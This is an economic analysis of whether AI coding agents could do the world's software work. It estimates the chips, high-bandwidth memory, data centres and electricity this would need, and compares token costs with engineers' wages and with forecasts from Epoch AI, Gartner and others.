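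The limited evidence on software itself suggests a weaker response. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps. Companies' demand for internal software could behave differently, since they may have long lists of improvements that were never worth an engineer's time.

The price of software may also fall much less than the cost of writing it. If half the price pays for things that agents do not make cheaper, such as servers, sales and customer support, even free programming would at most halve the price. With an elasticity of 2, customers would then buy four times as much software, compared with 100 times as much after a tenfold fall in price.

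## Whether memory chips, data centres or electricity run short first

In the central estimate, replacing today's software work takes 3 to 7 million GB200 or GB300 chips and 7 to 15 gigawatts of IT power. This requires memory for the chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many agents can run.

### How to find the limit

An estimator needs five facts about each input: how much the work needs, how much is available, how fast both are growing, how long it takes to add more, and what could replace it. It helps to express every input as the number of chips it could support. If there is enough today and the need grows faster than the supply, then

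**years until an input runs short = ln(available ÷ needed) ÷ ln(yearly growth of need ÷ yearly growth of supply)**

Suppose AI companies want 5 million chips, and that number triples every year. There is enough memory for 10 million chips, and that supply doubles every year. There is enough power for 15 million, but that supply grows only 20% a year. Power would run short after 1.2 years and memory after 1.7, even though there is enough power today for more chips than there is memory for.

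Companies can still avoid a shortage if they can add supply before it begins. For example, they can avoid a power shortage if new power takes four months to arrange, but not if it takes two years, even if they order today. A shortage of one input also reduces the need for the others. If factories can't make enough chips, data centres need less power. After finding the first shortage, the estimator therefore has to recalculate when the other inputs would run short.

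### The supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some were not yet running. About 16 million were operating by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

The total tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 13 million were added that year. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that pace, chipmakers would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million. Li found that the total grows 2.6-fold a year, which would bring it to 52 million. An older Epoch AI figure, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, is higher partly because it includes the surge of 2023.

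Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. However, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, or 1.8 times as fast as arithmetic capacity. That lead will probably shrink, because much of it seems to come from replacing one type of hardware with another. A GB300 chip in a rack serves about ten times as many agents as H100s with the same arithmetic speed. If such racks go from 25% to 50% of the world's arithmetic capacity, the average number of agents per unit of arithmetic rises 1.7-fold. Going from 50% to 75% raises it only 1.4-fold,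 and from 75% to 100% only 1.3-fold. After that, capacity for agents would grow no faster than arithmetic capacity unless Rubin brings a similar jump, which Nvidia's own tests suggest it could.

The 3 to 7 million chips in the central estimate have the same arithmetic speed as 7.5 to 17.5 million H100s. That is between half and slightly more than all of the capacity operating at the end of 2025, but a seventh to a third of the 52 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2026. A frontier model that costs four times as much to serve would need the equivalent of 30 to 70 million H100s.

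### What training and other uses leave

Most of these chips are already used for other work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use.

Epoch AI estimates compute use separately for five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The median estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million then operating. If all five split their capacity as OpenAI did in 2025, with half going to research and training, about 3 million were left for inference, or 19% of the operating total.

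About 41 million H100-equivalents should be operating by the end of 2026 if installation still takes three months. The same 19% of that total would be about 8 million, which barely reaches the bottom of the central range for software work. That capacity would also have to serve all chatbot users.

Some of those other users need little computing capacity. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products. Epoch AI assumes that one in nine is an output token, or about 130 million per second. Serving all of those with a model as large as Kimi K2.6 would take less than 1% of what the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 can produce with short requests. Training and research compete for much more of the capacity.

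The other 10 million H100-equivalents went to uses outside the five laboratories. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. Meta uses much of its capacity for recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Smaller developers, open models, and models for images, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

Companies that sell coding agents can get more chips by outbidding these users, and they have begun to. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. The most likely cause was buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. This source of chips is limited. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's capacity and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, running more agents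 would require factories to make more chips.

### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes most of the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages the parts about eight weeks before, so the HBM has to arrive by then. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

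The share of world supply that AI already uses is the best evidence of which part is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If they outbid every other buyer of HBM, they could make only about a tenth more chips. They could double their supply of logic by raising their share to 24%, which would leave less for makers of phones and PCs.

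Packaging was at first scarcer than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the shortage eased. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that HBM then became the scarcer of the two. All three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out in May 2026, and the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them.

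Spending figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% to 63% over those two years, according to Epoch AI. Part of the increase is due to chips having more memory, as a B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the older H200.

A shortage of HBM alone would not prevent agents from doing the world's software work. Li and Bye's count of agents through 2027 implies enough HBM for roughly 33 million GB300 chips over three years. Under the central estimate, agents doing this work would need a tenth to a fifth of those chips. With a frontier model that takes four times as much compute to serve, they would need between a third and 85%, and the upper end of that range would leave little for training or for other users.

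Operators can also run more agents on the HBM they have by starting a new session for each task, or by moving the KV caches of waiting agents to ordinary memory and solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis describes.

If memory makers catch up with demand, logic chips may be the next to run short. Nvidia's Rubin chips need TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and AI will take a larger share of advanced chip production than it did in 2025.

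### Data-centre construction

A company has to start building a data centre long before the chips for it are made. The largest AI data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while a chip takes a few months to make. A company that misjudges demand in 2026 will have either unused data centre space or chips it can't install in 2028.

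Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the IT power of the biggest sites as of November. The three currently largest sites already operate at the capacity shown, and each planned figure is for the completed site.

| Site | Operating now | Planned | Completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
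| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | – | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Automating the world's software work would take between 7 and 15 sites the size of New Carlisle. The five planned sites in the table total 9.1 gigawatts, which is within the central range, but their owners also want to use them for training.

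The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Agents don't need sites that large, because each agent needs only the rack that serves it, while a training run needs a huge number of chips exchanging results. Companies could spread the 7 to 15 gigawatts over 70 to 150 sites of 100 megawatts, wherever there is room.

Uptime Intelligence, which advises data-centre operators, has identified more than 350 data-centre projects announced since early 2021 that would each draw over 100 megawatts. Together, they would add more than 35 gigawatts if all were completed. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that 80% of the power planned in 2025 proposals is in North America. Announcing a project is easy, however, and a proposal may never get permits, funding or power.

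If construction became the main limit, delivered chips would pile up in warehouses, but nobody publishes a count of them. The gap of 4 million H100-equivalents between chips sold and chips operating at the end of 2025 is calculated from an assumed delay, so it cannot show whether the delay is growing. The only public indication is that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. At that company, at least, a lack of finished buildings was not delaying chips.

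### Electricity

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, close to New York State's peak demand. It multiplies the chips' own 12 gigawatts by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. The Decoder's lower figure of over 10 gigawatts probably counts only the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a factor of roughly two, which would make the total about 24 gigawatts.

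Automating software production would take 8 to 18 gigawatts in the central estimate, including cooling and other overhead. That is about 27% to 60% of the 30 gigawatts at existing sites, so running the agents there would displace a great deal of other work.

#### The connection to the grid

The United States has enough power plants for most hours of the year. But AI companies have struggled to connect to the grid, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Many have responded by generating power on site, usually with natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. Uptime Intelligence finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses, which would draw several gigawatts, plan to build and run their own power supply without a grid connection.

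Data centres that generate their own power from gas don't have to wait for the utility, but they do have to wait for turbines and permits, and local residents may be exposed to more air pollution. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's first Memphis data centre after the turbines arrived.

Reducing data centres' consumption at peak times could free more power than any of these plants would supply. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those peaks. That cut equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. Operators find it hard to cut back like this, particularly during training. Coding agents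 should be easier to pause, because much of their work can wait in a queue and a session can resume from its stored cache.

Electricity prices are mixed evidence of a power shortage. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts instead. They point to Texas, where data centres are also multiplying but prices rose no faster than the national average.

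#### How much power the chips will need

Forecasts of AI data centres' power demand differ widely. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites RAND research that these centres may need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. Ostrovsky projects that those in the United States could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025.

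Ostrovsky also reports that power requirements have roughly doubled every year. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so American data centres needed about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If demand kept doubling each year, it would pass 100 gigawatts in early 2028. Reaching 100 gigawatts only at the end of 2030 implies growth of about 35% a year.

### Memory or power

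Epoch AI treats the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit on the number of AI chips, but acknowledges that data-centre construction could delay their use. Artificial Analysis designed its AA-AgentPerf benchmark to count agents per megawatt because it considers power an increasing constraint on AI capacity.

The two views are partly compatible, because HBM supply limits how many chips the world can make, while power limits how many an operator can run at a given site. An operator with a fixed power connection should therefore choose hardware by agents per megawatt, even if memory is short worldwide. The evidence for a memory shortage is stronger, though, because three suppliers have sold out, whereas the benchmark only assumes that power is the limit.

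A GB300 chip needs about 2.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. The 33 million chips that HBM supply allows through 2027 would therefore need roughly 88 gigawatts. Chips from before 2025 might add 10 to 15 gigawatts, for a total of about 100 at the end of 2027. To reach that total from 30 gigawatts, the industry has to expand its power supply 1.8-fold a year, a little more slowly than the recent doubling. If the recent pace continues, there will be enough power for every chip, and memory will be the tighter limit worldwide through 2027.

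The margin is thinnest in the United States, whose share of the 100 gigawatts would be about 72. If American supply grew by only 35% a year, it would reach 40 gigawatts by then, and chips needing more than 30 gigawatts in total would have to go abroad or wait. Grid connections already delay individual American projects. Once memory makers open new production lines, power could become the main limit in the United States, probably from 2028, or sooner if turbines and permits take longer than companies expect.

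Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably produce enough electricity. American generation hasn't grown for decades mainly because demand hasn't either, and companies that can pay for AI chips can usually pay for the power to run them, which costs far less. This is a good argument about the long run, but it is less reassuring for a particular site that needs a grid connection next year.

China is short of chips. Chinese customers bought an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM from Samsung in December 2024, before new American export controls cut off nearly all sales. Only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to China since 2022. If that capacity uses the same share of the world's AI power, it needs about 3 gigawatts, a small load for an economy of China's size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest, but it has only 7% of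 the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Tenfold demand and 3.4-fold capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared demand for tokens, growing about tenfold a year, with the arithmetic capacity to produce them, growing 3.4-fold. Memory bandwidth, which matters more for the long contexts of coding agents, is growing 4.1-fold, but the difference for long requests was minimal in Epoch AI's model.

How soon demand exceeds capacity depends on the share of capacity that agents start with. About 19% of operating capacity went to inference at the five leading developers at the end of 2025. If half of that served coding agents, which is a guess, their share was about 10%. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, that share would almost triple each year, reaching 29% at the end of 2026, 87% at the end of 2027 and 100% early in 2028. The table shows how this date changes with the assumptions.

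| Share at the end of 2025 | Yearly growth of demand | Yearly growth of capacity | Years until demand equals capacity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.4-fold | 2.1 |
| 5% | 10-fold | 3.4-fold | 2.8 |
| 30% | 10-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.0 |
| 10% | 5-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.0 |
| 10% | 3-fold | 3.4-fold | never |

The date of the shortage depends most on how much demand grows. If demand grows fivefold instead of tenfold, the shortage comes almost four years later, whereas a sixfold difference in the starting share moves the date by less than two years.

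The number of tokens processed cannot keep growing tenfold a year for long. Providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens per second. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to 5 trillion per second, or about 600 for every person on earth.

The figure also measures total tokens, at Google and across all providers, rather than the need for chips. Longer agent sessions inflate these totals with cached input, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth came from small models. Tokens also became cheaper over the period. At launch, GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4. Some of the growth is therefore a response to lower prices, which a shortage would raise.

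The amount of existing software work also limits how far demand can grow. At long contexts, a tenth of the output of the racks sold by the end of 2025 is 50 million tokens per second, enough to do the work of about 1.4 million engineers. Doing the work of all 30 million engineers would take 21 times as much. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would reach that level in 1.3 years, in the spring of 2027, and use about 40% of capacity at that time. With a frontier model that needs four times as much compute to serve, demand would cover all 30 million engineers' work late in 2027 and use almost 80% of capacity. Any growth after that would have to come from software that nobody pays engineers to write today.

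Adoption also has less room to grow than token counts suggest. About 47% of developers already used AI daily in mid-2025, so new daily users could at most roughly double demand. Any further growth has to come from each developer handing over more work.

If demand catches up with capacity, the supply of chips will limit use, and prices and quotas will determine who gets access. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which improve fast enough that those users may hardly notice. In its view, the largest models would go to the work that earns the most per token, such as coding.

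## Whether the work would be affordable

Even with enough chips and power, employers will hand software work to agents only where agents cost less than engineers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that agents were far cheaper than engineers on tasks the agents could already do. An engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. Epoch AI priced all the tokens that GPT-5 used on METR's one-hour tasks at $10 per million, the rate for output tokens.

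If those tokens were all output, the estimate leaves out the cost of input. In the mix Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, a million output tokens come with about $49 of input at GPT-5's prices. Including that input would raise the estimate to between $6 and $59 an hour, and the top of that range overlaps with the engineer's pay.

### The cost of a finished task

The table gives the token cost per hour of human work replaced. The Opus rows use the central value of 3 million output tokens per engineer-day. The Steinberger rows assume that his agents did the work of 30 engineers.

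| Basis | Tokens per hour of human work |
|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on METR's one-hour tasks | $1–10 |
| Milkweed, METR tasks of 13 hours | $6 |
| Ord, GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| Ord, GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| Claude Opus prices, Epoch AI's mix of tokens | $23 |
| Claude Opus prices, recorded mix | $83 |
| Steinberger's agents, standard speed | $60 |
| Steinberger's agents, fast mode | $260 |

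Most of the low figures come from self-contained test tasks, while the higher ones come from long sessions on real projects or from tasks near the limit of what the model could do, so $23 to $83 is a more realistic range for the world's software than $1 to $10.

El-Ramly counts three costs of using AI agents: tokens, the time people spend directing and correcting the agents, and the servers that run the agents' tools. A rejected result adds to both token and labor costs, because the agent uses more tokens to try again and a person has to find the fault. El-Ramly cites an experiment by Alaswad and colleagues in which 22 developers completed 110 tasks with AI and spent more effort on checking and correcting the results than on anything else.

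If a person reviews every attempt, the cost of a finished task is the cost of tokens and review per attempt, divided by the success rate. Suppose a task would take an engineer three hours and cost $225, at $75 an hour. At Milkweed's $6 per hour of work, one attempt costs $18 in tokens, and a 15-minute review costs another $19. A finished task then costs about $80 at the 46% success rate that OpenAI measured in October for tasks of this length, and about $160 at the 23% rate from March. If reviewers notice the failures, the agent is cheaper than the engineer as long as it succeeds more than one time in six.

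Data from the company that He and colleagues studied allow a check against ordinary work. In early 2025 each of its developers produced 21 pull requests a month. If they also cost $75 an hour, or $12,600 a month, each pull request cost $600 in labour. By April 2026 each developer produced 44 a month, and the cost per pull request had fallen to about $305, including $19 for Claude Code. If AI caused only a 1.5-fold increase in output, as the comparison between developers suggests, AI alone would have lowered the cost to about $430. Both figures include failed attempts and review, since the developers' pay covers all their time. Tokens made up only about 6% of the cost, but these developers still did much of the work themselves.

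### The bill for the whole world

The table gives the world's yearly bill at several levels of use, calculated by multiplying the daily cost per engineer by 30 million engineers and 250 working days. All costs are at the prices that customers pay. The July figure for OpenAI's researchers comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026).

| Level of use | Tokens per day | World bill per year |
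|---|---:|---:|
| Average Claude Code developer | $13 | $0.1 trillion |
| Median OpenAI researcher, July | $162 | $1.2 trillion |
| Median OpenAI researcher, mid-August | $600 | $4.5 trillion |
| Median OpenAI researcher, October | $2,400 | $18 trillion |
| OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | $52 trillion |

At $50 to $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 30 million engineers would cost $3 to $6 trillion. This overstates the global wage bill, because most engineers live in countries with lower pay. If engineers worldwide cost half as much on average, the bill is $1.5 to $3 trillion. Agents used at the August median would therefore cost more than the engineers they replaced, unless each agent did the work of several engineers.

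The $52 trillion bill is more than 40% of world output, which is around $120 trillion a year. It would be one and a half times the output of the United States, based on projections used in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) that imply an average American GDP of about $35 trillion for 2025 to 2032.

Nobody could pay $4.5 trillion a year, so the figure cannot be a forecast. OpenAI pays only what it costs to produce its researchers' tokens, and their use changes so fast that basing the estimate on July or on August changes the world bill almost fourfold. According to the software vendor Rework, the research firm Gartner put the market for coding agents in companies at about $10 billion a year in April 2026, or one 450th of that bill. Every engineer could use as many tokens as OpenAI's researchers only if tokens became much cheaper or each engineer's agents produced far more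 than an engineer does today.

### List prices and the cost of serving

A list price includes the seller's profit and part of its research and training costs. If Anthropic keeps half the price as gross profit, as Epoch AI guesses OpenAI does, an engineer-day priced at $180 to $660 on Opus costs Anthropic $90 to $330 to serve. The same number of output tokens costs about $36 with Kimi K2.6, assuming Epoch AI's token mix, and Moonshot probably sells that model close to cost.

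Electricity is a small part of either figure. The 11.5 kilowatt-hours in the central estimate would cost $1.15 at ten cents each. Nearly all the rest pays for chips and buildings, so the cost of serving depends mostly on how much work each chip does before it becomes obsolete.

Some critics think that AI companies sell tokens at a loss. Nanos, a SemiAnalysis employee, disagrees in his talk *From Fab To Token*. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI and Anthropic are highly profitable, based on what the two companies disclosed when raising money. Both views may be partly right, since a company can profit on each token and still lose money after paying to train its next model. Heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions may also use many times more than their monthly fee covers.

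#### The price of speed

The cost of serving agents faster depends on the chip. Nanos compares chips on requests with 8,000 input tokens at speeds above 100 tokens per second for each user. A million tokens cost over $2 to produce on H100s and less than 10 cents on GB200s. Nanos calls this a cherry-picked benchmark, but it illustrates why the owner of older chips might not offer a fast mode.

Steinberger's bill reflects the prices customers pay. According to The Next Web, his 100 agents cost $1.3 million a month with fast mode, or about $13,000 each. Without it, they would have cost $300,000, or $3,000 each. The article describes this saving as about 70%, but its totals imply 77%.

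The extra speed cost the team about $1,400 an hour around the clock. If a developer's time is worth $75 an hour, the three people on the team could not have saved that much even if they had spent every hour waiting for agents. Fast mode would make sense for them only if finishing the software sooner was worth a great deal. It is much easier to justify for one developer waiting for one agent, because saving 11 minutes of waiting covers the extra $14 per agent-hour.

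### Budgets and quotas

Companies that encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible soon began to reconsider. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then introduced spending caps. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks after non-engineers ran up large bills on tasks like turning PDFs into slides. Meta and Amazon also pulled back, according to 凤凰网.

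Caps of this kind ration tokens by job as well as by price. An engineer may keep a large allowance while a colleague in marketing loses access to the best models, even though tokens cost the same for both. This leaves more chips for software work than cutting everyone's allowance equally would.

A few firms spend much more on tokens than most. SemiAnalysis spends about 30% as much on tokens as on pay, and uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month. These figures are consistent with each other. At Opus prices, a million tokens in the recorded mix of token types cost about 80 cents, so 5 billion cost $4,000 a month, which is 30% of monthly pay for someone earning $160,000 a year. The firm's analysts use agents for spreadsheets and charts as well as code, and say some of this work would not have been possible without them.

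Sellers also ration use in other ways. Anthropic sets lower quotas at peak hours, which moves work to times when chips would otherwise be idle. This costs Anthropic almost nothing and saves it from buying chips for the busiest hours. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also stopped subscribers to its Claude Pro and Max plans from using OpenClaw and other outside agent programs. OpenAI instead let OpenClaw's users run agents on a $23 monthly subscription. One agent used as heavily as Steinberger's would cost about 130 times that much at list prices, so a flat rate is sustainable only if most subscribers use far less or the seller limits their use.

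### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In June 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, because developers are using more and more tokens and sellers are replacing fixed licences with charges based on use. Gartner analyst Nitish Tyagi said that developers "typically optimise for speed and convenience, not for cost" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

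El-Ramly describes some of the evidence behind the forecast. In Gartner's survey, nearly a quarter of technology leaders spent $200 to $500 a month per developer on coding tokens, and about 6% spent more than $2,000. One task given to an autonomous agent can trigger five to thirty model calls.

At an average salary of $100,000 (the low end of Epoch AI's hourly range over a full year), a company that spends $500 a month per developer would have to increase its spending 17-fold to match the salary. To get there by the end of 2028, its spending would have to grow about threefold a year, or 1.8-fold a year if it started from $2,000 a month. Such growth is possible, since spending at He and colleagues' company rose 20-fold in nine months, though from only $42 a month.

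Gartner also predicted in March that running a model with a trillion weights would cost over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, but in August it predicted that the inference cost of each multi-step agent task would rise more than fivefold through 2028. The two forecasts are consistent if customers move to larger models and give them longer tasks. But a fivefold rise would bring a cost of $500 a month to only $2,500 a month, or $30,000 a year, so developers would also have to run more than three times as many tasks.

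The June forecast is weak because employers can refuse to pay. If a company keeps a developer on a $100,000 salary and spends another $100,000 on tokens, it needs about twice the output to break even. In Demirer and colleagues' data, developers with the full set of AI tools made 30% more releases, which would justify spending about $30,000 on tokens. Agents will have to improve a great deal before most companies knowingly spend as much on them as on developers' salaries. The caps at Uber and elsewhere suggest that finance departments have noticed the gap between spending and output.

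Companies could save money even if the forecast came true. Suppose a firm with 100 developers, each costing $100,000 a year, cut its staff to 20 and spent $2 million a year on tokens. It would spend $100,000 on tokens per remaining developer, but its total cost would fall from $10 million to $4 million. Spending per developer is therefore a poor measure of whether agents are affordable, and spending per finished piece of work is better.

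### What a gigawatt must earn

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt in total costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $28 billion, the buildings for $11 billion and the power infrastructure for $2 billion. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gives a rougher figure of $50 billion on StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*.

Building the 8 to 18 gigawatts of total power in the central estimate would cost $330 to $740 billion, at $41 billion per gigawatt. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, but that exceeds their combined operating cash flow, and they increasingly depend on lenders. If the work required a frontier model that needs 30 to 60 gigawatts of IT power, the infrastructure would cost $1.5 to $3 trillion.

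The owners have to recover this money before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. For an investment that must return r a year over n years, the yearly payment is

**payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

At a 10% return, $28 billion of equipment that lasts six years requires $6.4 billion a year. If the buildings and power infrastructure last 20 years, they require another $1.5 billion a year. An owner who keeps half of revenue after operating costs therefore needs about $16 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt.

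Van Nieuwerburgh's fuller model gives a slightly higher figure. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that 188 gigawatts of capacity would have to earn $3.55 trillion a year, or $19 billion per gigawatt, assuming the same return, margin and equipment life. The requirement rises to $29 billion per gigawatt if owners keep only a third of revenue, or to $30 billion if equipment lasts three years instead of six.

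A speaker on the Dwarkesh Podcast put the rent for OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing at $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt a year. That is below $19 billion, but a landlord has fewer costs than a company that also develops and sells AI. By the simple calculation above, a landlord that keeps 80% of the rent needs only $10 billion.

At $19 billion per gigawatt, agents doing the world's software work would have to bring in $160 to $340 billion a year in the central estimate, or $21 to $45 per engineer-day. With the frontier model, they would have to bring in $680 billion to $1.4 trillion, or about $90 to $180 per engineer-day. At today's Opus prices, customers would pay up to $660 per engineer-day. The difference could be profit and research costs, or cached tokens that cost much less to process than Anthropic charges for them. In the long run, competition could bring prices closer to the lower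 figures, and agents would then be much cheaper than engineers in rich countries.

### When price limits the work

The most an employer would pay for a gigawatt is the cost of the engineers it could replace. If 18 gigawatts do the work of 30 million engineers, each gigawatt replaces about 417 million engineer-days a year. With a frontier model that takes four times as much power to serve, each gigawatt replaces about 104 million. The table multiplies these figures by the daily cost of an engineer and leaves out the cost of human review.

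| Engineer's cost per day | Model like Kimi K2.6 | Frontier model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $42 billion | $10 billion |
| $400 | $167 billion | $42 billion |
| $800 | $333 billion | $83 billion |

With the cheaper model, every value is far above the $19 billion that a gigawatt must earn. If such a model could do the whole job, nearly all employers would want it, and the supply of chips would limit use before the cost of producing tokens did. With the frontier model, employers whose engineers cost $100 a day could not cover even the owners' costs, so they would keep their staff however many chips were available. Tokens cost about the same everywhere but wages vary, so agents would replace engineers in San Francisco long before they replaced engineers in poorer countries.

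A shortage of compute raises the price that employers have to beat. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that a gigawatt is worth $40 billion a year with contracts disclosed by data-centre companies. Deals for three to six months match that price, but contracts for five years or more are priced at only a quarter to just under half of it. At $40 billion per gigawatt per year, replacing an engineer who costs $400 a day with the frontier model would barely save money, even if the AI company took no profit.

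The price gap between short and long contracts suggests that buyers expect the shortage to ease. If the first year of a five-year contract is worth $40 billion and the average over all five years is $10 to $20 billion a year, the other four years are worth an average of $2.5 to $15 billion each, ignoring interest. The expected fall is probably smaller than this, because owners also accept less in return for a guaranteed tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that prices during today's shortage cannot show what owners will earn once the data centres now under construction open.

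Token prices are a less reliable sign of scarcity than chip rents. ITPro cites the LLM Token Expenditure Index, which fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September, in a year when chip rents had been rising. The average token can get cheaper while chip rents rise because newer chips and better caching produce more tokens per hour, and customers trying to save money switch to cheaper models. Shortages may also lead to tighter quotas, slower replies or a higher charge for fast mode, none of which changes the list price of a standard token.
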